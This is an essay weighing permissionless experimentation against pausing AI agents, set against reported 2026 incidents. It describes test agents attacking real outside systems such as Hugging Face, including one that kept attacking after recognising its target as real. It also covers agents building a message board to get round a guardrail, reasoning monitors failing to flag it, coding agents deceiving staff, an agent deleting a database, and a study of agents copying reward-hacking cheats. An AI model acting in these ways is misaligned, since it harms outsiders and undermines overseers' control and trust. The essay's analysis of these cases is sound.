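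In some of these runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. That probably contributed, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had told them which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional.

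Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's case, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed another incident at Irregular on 4 August, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that happened to share a name with a fictional target.

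The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and one of OpenAI's, trace back to the same kind of mistake at one supplier, so they are not independent failures of containment. But the mistake also worked as a crude experiment. Models from three developers, trained separately, had access to the open internet during an exercise, and some from each developer attacked outsiders. The supplier's error explains the access, but something about the models, or about the way people set these tasks, must explain the attacks.

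### Loss of control, or badly run tests

Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, arguing that the companies have lost control of their models. He says each had promised to stop or slow down if its technology outran its safeguards, and that this has now happened. He calls on them to pause AI development and says he and his Senate colleagues will act if they don't. He also cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses, which is unrelated to these tests.

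The promises are the strongest part of the letter. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders asserts without argument that this level has been reached, but OpenAI moved closer to his view two weeks later, when it wrote that its upcoming Astra models might have critical hacking capabilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped some of its training for that long. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training.

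Senator Sanders's office later complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour its pledge. That gives too little credit to OpenAI's halt, which the company says was costly. Still, OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could not hold it to either decision, which is much of what Sanders objects to.

His letter is weakest where it treats the incidents as all alike. It says that Anthropic's and Meta's models "similarly escaped", when in fact they left through an opening that already existed. Londoño (2026) makes this objection in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In his view, those two cases came from human error in setting up the tests, and holding back the products for it would be unfair. He concedes that OpenAI's incident is a stronger case of lost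 control, since the agents did something the testers had not foreseen. He concludes that companies should build better test environments and let defenders use the most capable models. He argues that a pause would give attackers time to catch up.

Londoño was relying on Anthropic's July account, in which the models mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. The September revision contradicts much of that account. A wrong setting cannot explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, or why Mythos 5 continued as evidence against its theory mounted. Londoño also leaves out the AISI case, where the internet access was deliberate.

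His advice about testing is sound but limited, and the developers have largely taken it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules that require outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds and watch the run as it happens. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But OpenAI's repair in early July gives reason to be less confident that companies will learn what they need to from each incident. Agents defeated it almost as soon as it was finished, because the security team's leaders hadn't heard about the message board that people elsewhere in the company had seen weeks before. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it an "open secret" among AI developers that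 they had long expected an incident like this. If so, OpenAI had more reason than most to act on the early signs.

The argument about defence also has some merit. Hugging Face used open-source AI models, which it ran itself, to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. The episode therefore shows that defenders benefit from capable AI, but not that they need the newest models. Hugging Face also bore much of the burden of the incident, although it had never agreed to take part in a test.

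### Whether ordinary safeguards would have worked

The developers say, more narrowly, that the safeguards on their released models would have prevented or caught the behaviour. If true, this would limit what anyone can infer from the incidents about the products people use.

In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic said in July that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and its September tests mostly support this. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth,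 and the filters that Claude Code uses when it runs without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5 altogether, because that reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated.

The claim is probably true of these incidents. But the developers tested it on events they had already studied, and the METR and Redwood investigators were not allowed to examine it. An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but the people who looked at the result let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its staff to halt the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have helped more in June than a better detector.

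A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs large numbers of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. One agent devised a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. When agents can share what they find, the chance that at least one misbehaves matters more than the chance that any particular one does.

Some people use these models without the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic gives some early-access partners versions with fewer restrictions for defensive security work, and says that partners with access to Mythos 5 run it without the filters against hacking. It is writing rules for these partners. AISI also warns of harm from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source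 model can decide which safeguards to keep.

### What a halt to deployment would have changed

A ban on deploying agents would not have prevented any of these incidents, since they all happened in testing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, and the behaviour first appeared while OpenAI was training its models. Sanders asks for a pause in development, which could have covered that training if it was broad enough. A halt to deployment alone might have led to more such tests, because developers would need results to show that the halt could end.

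The incidents are therefore better evidence for rules on how companies train and test powerful models than for taking agents away from users. In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked how the company governs decisions to reduce a model's safeguards during evaluation and how its containment works (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Common Dreams that governments can't rely only on tests made just before commercial release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face breach, but as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, its reporting duty leaves out events during structured testing.

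It is harder to say how far the behaviour would carry over to agents in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. For an agent told to break into one computer, breaking into the wrong one is only a small departure from its instructions. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

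On the other hand, some of the conditions behind this behaviour are common in ordinary work, such as an impossible task, an unsecured credential and little supervision. The agent that used a stray token to delete PocketOS's database had not been told to attack anything, and the coding agents that tried to deceive OpenAI's staff were doing internal work, not taking a hacking test. These cases don't show that a deployed agent would attack a stranger's servers, but they make it harder to attribute the summer's behaviour entirely to the tests.

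The evidence is most relevant to agents that do security work, or that run for days with wide access and few safeguards. The summer's incidents are a good reason to require isolation, monitoring and a tested shutdown method before anyone deploys such agents. The evidence has very little relevance to an agent that can read an inbox and claim a refund.

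## The case for permissionless experimentation

If the summer's hacking tests have little bearing on an agent that claims refunds, anyone who wants to restrict that agent needs another reason. Adam Thierer holds that they must produce the reason first, and that people may deploy the agent until they do. His argument predates AI agents, but several think tanks applied it to them in 2026, and the US government took a version of it to the G20, the forum of large economies. It has five premises:

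1. People find out what agents are good for, and what is wrong with them, mainly by using them.
2. Most of the harm that agents do is small, visible and correctable.
3. Regulators can't foresee which designs will matter, so early rules freeze the wrong ones.
4. Existing law on fraud, contract, negligence and computer misuse already covers the harm.
5. Restraint has costs that go uncounted, including lost services, protected incumbents, weaker cyber defence and activity that moves abroad.

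On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict agents. The premises of the argument depend on one another. For example, learning from mistakes is attractive only if the mistakes are tolerable, and leaving harm to the courts is fair only if the law covers that harm.

### Learning from use

Thierer argues for the first premise most fully in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). Firms make mistakes, redesign their products and end up selling better and cheaper ones. A rule requiring advance approval cuts this process short. It can also miss the harms that matter, because officials can only write rules against problems they have thought of, and some problems are discovered only through experience.

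Agents fit this description well, since their behaviour depends on the tools and files around them and no developer can recreate every customer's setup. The gap in Railway's undo window, for example, became obvious only when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own checks but did far worse in hospitals. That supports the premise, but it also shows that failures may harm people, such as patients, who never chose to experiment.

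Also, the premise shows only that somebody has to use agents in real conditions, which a trial with fifty customers would achieve. It doesn't show that everybody must be free to use them. A defender of permissionless experimentation can reply that a company could learn from a trial whether its refund agent works, but not what thousands of strangers would do with an agent they could alter freely, as OpenClaw's users did. That seems right. Open access is better for finding uses than for finding faults, though it revealed plenty of both in OpenClaw.

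### How small and how correctable

Most of the recorded accidents fit the second premise. PocketOS got its data back within days, and Lemkin recovered his by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about the testing incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They expect AI to develop continuously, and they observe that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If that pattern holds, society gets its warnings before serious harm occurs. It may not hold, though, because agents that were good at hiding their traces would leave fewer incidents to find, so the record was always likely to consist of incidents involving clumsy agents.

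A company may also be able to recover from a mistake that does lasting harm to someone else. The customers who arrived to collect cars on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a published post. Thierer's learning process works best when the firm that makes the mistake also bears the consequences.

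Defenders of permissionless experimentation usually reply that every technology puts some risk on bystanders, and that the law compensates them afterwards because nobody could ask them all beforehand. Cars are an example, but drivers generally need a licence and insurance before they drive, so the comparison supports more regulation than these defenders want.

Some harms cannot be corrected. A host can restore a deleted database, but nobody can take back a private message once a stranger has copied it. Most losses of this kind are bearable, and the premise only claims "most". But the number of harms is a poor guide to their total size. If 999 agents each waste £50 and one shuts down a hospital, the hospital accounts for nearly all the damage even though nearly all the harms are small.

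### Faults that agents copy from one another

A fault may spread before anyone corrects it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School measured how readily this happens among coding agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and set the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

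Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass a test and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent submitted code that failed, or reported the bad test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the bad test. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

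When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could read one another's earlier code in a shared record, which labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, a third of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

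Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 34% went on to cheat, though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. In another experiment, where the cheat had been accepted, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later overturned that decision. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted.

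Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on trial and error. A company learns from a mistake by spotting and rejecting it, but here other agents still learned how to cheat from the rejected work. A busy company might not even notice the mistake, because the cheats passed a faulty automatic check that it might have no reason to doubt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared methods in much the same way.

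But the 94% finding is narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the bad test every time. The cheating also didn't always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

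Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then. A company could do both now without any new law. A researcher found the fault by deliberately testing agents in groups, before it had harmed anyone, which ought to worry defenders of the first premise.

### Rules that arrive too early

Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. Outdated rules could block new agent designs. For example, if a legislature had required in 2024 that a person approve every action an agent takes, the newer design in which users review a whole plan at the start might now be illegal.

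In the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson explains why legislatures make such mistakes. They lack detailed knowledge of how people use a technology and have to guess how it will develop. Cumbersome procedures then discourage agencies from revising the rules. But Dickinson admires the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, for its stability. So an old rule isn't necessarily a bad one, and the Deloitte figure can't show how many of those regulations needed updating. The danger comes mostly from rules that assume a technology has a particular design.

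Many precautions for agents make no such assumption. R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026) applies the doctrine most directly to the summer's incidents. In it, Mark Dalton argues that containment is a well-understood problem that predates the AI boom by decades. He concludes that the developers need better engineering and more security professionals on their test teams, and that new oversight bodies are the wrong response because the market is already starting to supply solutions. His argument is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because if engineers have understood the problem for decades, regulators need no special foresight to require the solution.

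Dalton could still argue that a requirement is unnecessary because companies will act without one, but the evidence for that isn't good. Kapoor and Narayanan, who agree with Dalton that the incidents are primarily a security problem, now admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The third premise is stronger as an objection to the details of a rule than as an objection to having a rule at all. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the House bill on agent security would give the US standards agency a year to write standards for checking what agents do, keeping tamper-proof logs and maintaining an inventory of the agents in use. The field changes so quickly that a standard naming today's tools might be out of date by the time it was published, but tamper-proof logs should still be useful. The standards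 would also be voluntary for most organisations, which limits the damage a bad one could do.

### Shopping agents and the law already in force

"Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes, and a swindler who uses an agent is as guilty as one who uses a telephone. *Counterpoint* adds that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can already act against unfair and deceptive practices. The fourth premise is strongest when a person uses an agent to break the law, and weaker when the agent does something nobody intended. The main US statute on computer misuse, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's servers.

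In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, written in early 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Clemens expects shopping agents to track thousands of listings at once and buy whatever suits the customer. Clemens argues that most of the risks, such as fraud and unauthorised payments, are familiar from other digital payments, so existing law should largely apply and courts will work out how.

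The same article then identifies a large gap in that law. A federal rule called Regulation E gives US consumers the right to dispute mistaken electronic transfers. It also lets a consumer authorise a payment by "card, code, or other means", which presumably includes giving an agent one's login. If the agent then orders forty lamps instead of four, or pays a price with an extra zero that any person would have noticed, the consumer would, on Clemens's reading, have no right to dispute the payment under the rule, wherever the mistake occurred. It is also unclear whether a purchasing agent's settings would satisfy the US law that requires executives of public companies to personally certify their internal financial controls.

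Clemens wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make clear that people who authorise an agent keep their right to have errors corrected. That would be a new rule for an industry that is still taking shape, adopted before most of the harm has occurred. A defender of the doctrine can still accept it, because it wouldn't require anyone to ask permission. The fourth premise then becomes the weaker claim that existing law covers most harm from agents once somebody has fixed the parts that assume a human buyer. Kapoor and Narayanan also want a fix, a clear policy that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which may or may not make the companies more careful.

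The shopping case also weakens the third premise. Clemens warns that the longer agents spread without clear rules, the more likely costly workarounds are to become the industry standard. So delaying rules can lock in a bad design, just as adopting them too early can.

### What restraint costs

The best-known estimate of deaths caused by regulatory delay concerns driverless cars. *Counterpoint* cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a delay of 25% to 112,400. These figures depend on the cars being as safe as their supporters hope, and on the delay doing nothing to make them safer. A comparable figure for shopping agents would be harder to produce and surely much less dramatic, since these agents mainly save people time and money.

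R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, instead cites a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure measures what companies expect to spend, not what the public would lose if some agents had to meet conditions. The bill the paper attacks would also pause AI development, which is a different policy from setting conditions on agents.

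The evidence on incumbents is more concrete. Dickinson recounts that after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, two smaller platforms struggled with the law. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. A licensing scheme for agents would probably be hard on small developers in the same way. The largest AI companies, however, aren't asking for the protection that regulation supposedly gives them, which is a little awkward for this argument. According to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), they want less regulation, or else to shape the rules as governments write them. Dickinson would predict the second of these wishes.

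On cyber defence, R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they have to wait for the most powerful security tools. The autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks makes this more pressing. The institute's *Model Panic* (2026) adds that fear of open models is causing the US to lose ground to China. But rules about deployment are less likely than rules about development to drive activity abroad, because a foreign company that wants American customers generally has to follow American rules on what it sells them.

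All these harms depend on how severe the restriction is. A duty to keep logs is a small burden, while a halt on the strongest models could deprive a hospital of its best defence. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, says there are better ways to balance the risks than "shutting down innovation". That is a good argument against a pause, but it is compatible with many conditions on deployment. The harms of permitting deployment can also go uncounted, especially when they fall on a deployer's customers.

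### The US position at the G20

The US government made much of this argument to G20 ministers at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. It urged the other members to avoid creating new rules for AI and, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, planned to ask them not to set up new institutions to govern it either. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, summarized the second and third premises when he told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026).

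The G20 (2026) statement is milder and doesn't mention AI agents. Its "Carolina Principles" favour applying each sector's existing rules to new technology where appropriate, and limiting new regulation to novel issues that those rules can't address. This is close to the fourth premise. But the statement also allows for "risk-based approaches" to deployment and calls on members to develop their own policies. Every member backed it, including China and Russia, though this is less impressive because it requires so little change from any of them.

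The US wasn't entirely following its own advice. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some of the most advanced models before deployment. In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, says Europe and the US often end up addressing the same safety concerns. By preparing this framework, the White House concedes that some faults are worth looking for before people use a model, even if the review is voluntary.

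### Thierer's exception

In the Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer also accepts the most extreme precautionary controls, but only for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threatening to life and limb. His examples are autonomous weapons and some police profiling software, as in *Counterpoint*. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position more narrowly, as allowing experiments unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat".

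The scope of Thierer's exception depends on how the items in his list combine. If a harm had to have every feature on the list, the exception would rarely apply in time, because a catastrophe that is already immediate and highly probable leaves little time to legislate. If any one feature were enough, the exception would apply to almost everything, even an agent that often buys the wrong lamp, since that harm is both tangible and highly probable. Thierer presumably means something in between, where a graver harm can qualify with less certainty, and his remarks on proportionality support this reading. But then the exception could cover an agent with even a small chance of shutting down a power grid.

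Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. Thierer and the supporters of a pause agree that some things are too dangerous to learn about by trial and error, but they disagree about whether the most capable agents are among them. That depends on how likely the worst outcomes are and whether anyone could stop one in progress. Thierer predicted in 2022 that most failures of AI would be mundane, and the record of deployed agents has largely supported him so far. The testing incidents and the criminal break-ins are harder to classify, because they actually happened but fell far short of catastrophe.

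Facts alone won't settle who should bear the burden of proof. R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* compares the precautionary principle to treating innovations as "guilty until proven innocent", a standard it says people generally reject as unfair when applied to individuals. The comparison is weak. Courts presume innocence largely because punishing an innocent person is a serious wrong, and software isn't owed that protection. Its developer also tends to know far more about it than a critic. For instance, outsiders couldn't check Amazon's account of its outages because Amazon had the records. If critics must prove their case, they need access to the evidence, and a duty to report incidents would give them some without stopping anyone from deploying an agent.

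Current defenders of the doctrine accept some new rules. After the November election, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño 2026) called for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier 2026), also for Cato, would limit new governance to clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. The gap in Regulation E would probably qualify. But both of Frazier's grounds concern obstacles to AI, and an outsider injured by an agent doesn't obviously fall under either.

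### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

Someone can share Thierer's impatience with restrictions and still think that existing institutions are inadequate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will affect how fast AI changes society more than its capabilities will.

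They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Many chief executives of AI companies talk this way, and they note that some of the industry's strongest critics do too, and therefore focus on slowing capabilities down. They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Like Thierer, they complain about resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

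Kapoor and colleagues differ most clearly from *Counterpoint* in their example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Some people conclude that AI won't change much, while *Counterpoint* treats slow approval mainly as a reason for regulators to get out of the way. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. That requires regulators who are better at their work, and removing rules won't make them better. They also want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on restricting access to them.

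Slow adoption would give institutions time to prepare, which makes the second premise look safer, but adoption isn't equally slow everywhere. A hospital may take years to trust an agent with prescriptions, whereas Moltbook filled up with agents in less than a week, and criminals can start using agents without formal approval. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and they now think the chance of widespread attacks by agents justifies urgent action.

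## The case for pausing deployment

Kapoor and Narayanan want urgent action on attacks by agents, but they would take it while agents stay in use. Supporters of a pause would stop first. Applied to AI agents, their argument runs:

1. Developers can't yet make agents reliably stay within their instructions.
2. Some of the resulting harm would be grave, irreversible or too fast for any human response.
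3. People would use the time gained to improve safeguards.
4. Governments could enforce a halt without others filling the gap.
5. Lighter measures would not do.

A halt is hard to justify if any one of these premises fails. For instance, if others did fill the gap, a halt would take agents away from careful users while careless users kept them. Hardly anyone prominent defends the whole argument for every agent. Most proposals called pauses concern developing new models, and some wouldn't stop anything yet.

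Headlines often confuse planning for a pause with calling for one. In June 2026 Anthropic said that developers should establish a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or stop development, in case AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), was accurate, but CNA's, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), misreported the proposal as a call to pause.

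### A permanent bar on full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for permanently ruling out fully autonomous agents. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026.

They sort systems into five levels by how much control passes from people to the software. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when it summarises a receipt. At the second, a "router" picks between paths a programmer has set, such as sending a message to the refunds team or the sales team. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, as the refund agent does. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it. If the streaming company's site refused the claim,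 such an agent could write a program to get round the refusal.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the faults of language models, which make mistakes and behave inconsistently. These faults do more damage the more the model controls. A model that only calls tools may pick the wrong one, a multi-step agent can build further mistakes on the first, and with a fully autonomous agent nothing limits the result. Up to the fourth level, the multi-step agent, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and can cause a breach they didn't foresee. One failure then leads to others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent to steal confidential information can also use it to damage the user's finances and find new victims. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against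 these risks, so they would stop at the fourth level, where people keep some control.

They based this view on a review of product claims, industry surveys, case studies and news coverage for 14 values. They judged that risk rises with autonomy for nine of these, including safety, privacy and security, and that autonomy can increase both benefits and risks for the other five, such as efficiency. These are judgements, not measurements of harm. They also fit awkwardly with the claim of "no clear benefit", since by the same account more autonomy often makes an agent more useful. A safer argument would have been that the last step adds more risk than benefit.

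A bigger problem is that full autonomy is defined inconsistently. The list of levels puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top, which would include Claude Code and most other coding agents now in use. Elsewhere the definition is code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The narrower definition is more sensible, but it makes the agent's permissions matter more than its ability to write code. PocketOS's database would have been no safer with a multi-step agent that had the same token and a general tool for sending web requests.

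They had warned, among other things, that an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they improvised a message board and a route to the internet.

Mitchell and colleagues close with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for a human veto over irreversible decisions, but a law can require a veto while agents stay in use. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents on much the same basis. They give no condition for lifting their bar on fully autonomous agents, so it isn't a pause. They would apply it even to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person.

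### Halting, slowing and preparing to slow

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to temporarily halt the most advanced AI development while Congress sets up a federal agency to oversee it. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* quotes Casar as saying in September, "This isn't a pause on all AI." He described it as a pause on "the most dangerous kind of research and development". Under that description, today's refund agents could stay in use.

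In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for something milder. Companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that this "pacing" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He was persuaded partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, now that it does more of the work of building its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a swarm of more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe.

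His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

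The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July, asks for even less. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

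Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Many senior people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Summer Yue, whose agent had deleted her email in February, also signed. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, signatories made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

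Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds the letter too mild. He argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. He also complains that "emerging risks" could mean agents that break out of tests today or machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz agrees that the vagueness is deliberate, but defends it as the way to get so many people to sign. That is probably true, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular measure. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more detached. It finds good evidence of progress towards automated AI research and much less certainty about the danger, but still favours some preparation.

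### Disobedience and the worst case

The record supports the first premise quite well. Mythos 5 kept attacking as evidence mounted that its targets were real, and 7% of the coding agents that worked alone in Vaid's experiments cheated despite explicit instructions not to. One signatory at Google DeepMind observes that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

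Thousands of AI agents may run on the same model and share its faults, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Human employees also break rules, but usually only one person is at fault, so nobody shuts a bank because a clerk once exceeded her authority.

Still, a system built on an unreliable model can be fairly safe if its permissions are tight. The first premise therefore supports a pause only where tight permissions aren't enough, because the work requires very broad access or the agent can hack its way around them.

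As worded, the second premise is too easy to satisfy, because speed alone is enough. Nobody could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, yet the company got its data back. Justifying a pause requires a prospect of harm that is both severe and hard to undo. Amodei's example is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could use a botnet to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

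It is too early to check this. The inference from Hugging Face is reasonable, since more skilful agents with the same disregard for limits would do more harm. But how much more depends on how quickly defenders, who also have AI, improve.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismisses the warnings. At a Politico conference on 16 September he called the idea that humanity faces extinction a "hoax", according to White. He added that existing regulations hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools. But the second premise makes a weaker claim than extinction. The botnet Amodei describes would be a disaster even if everyone survived it, so someone can agree with Sacks about extinction and still want to halt the most capable agents.

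Others suspect Amodei's motives. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay makes the case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic. Such suspicion is a good reason for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

Even if Amodei is right about the danger, the first agents able to build such a botnet would probably be running inside the company that trained them, as OpenAI's prototype was. Taking agents away from customers would not stop those internal agents.

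### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He argues that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to study today's models before building stronger ones, but it gives no reason to withdraw today's models from use.

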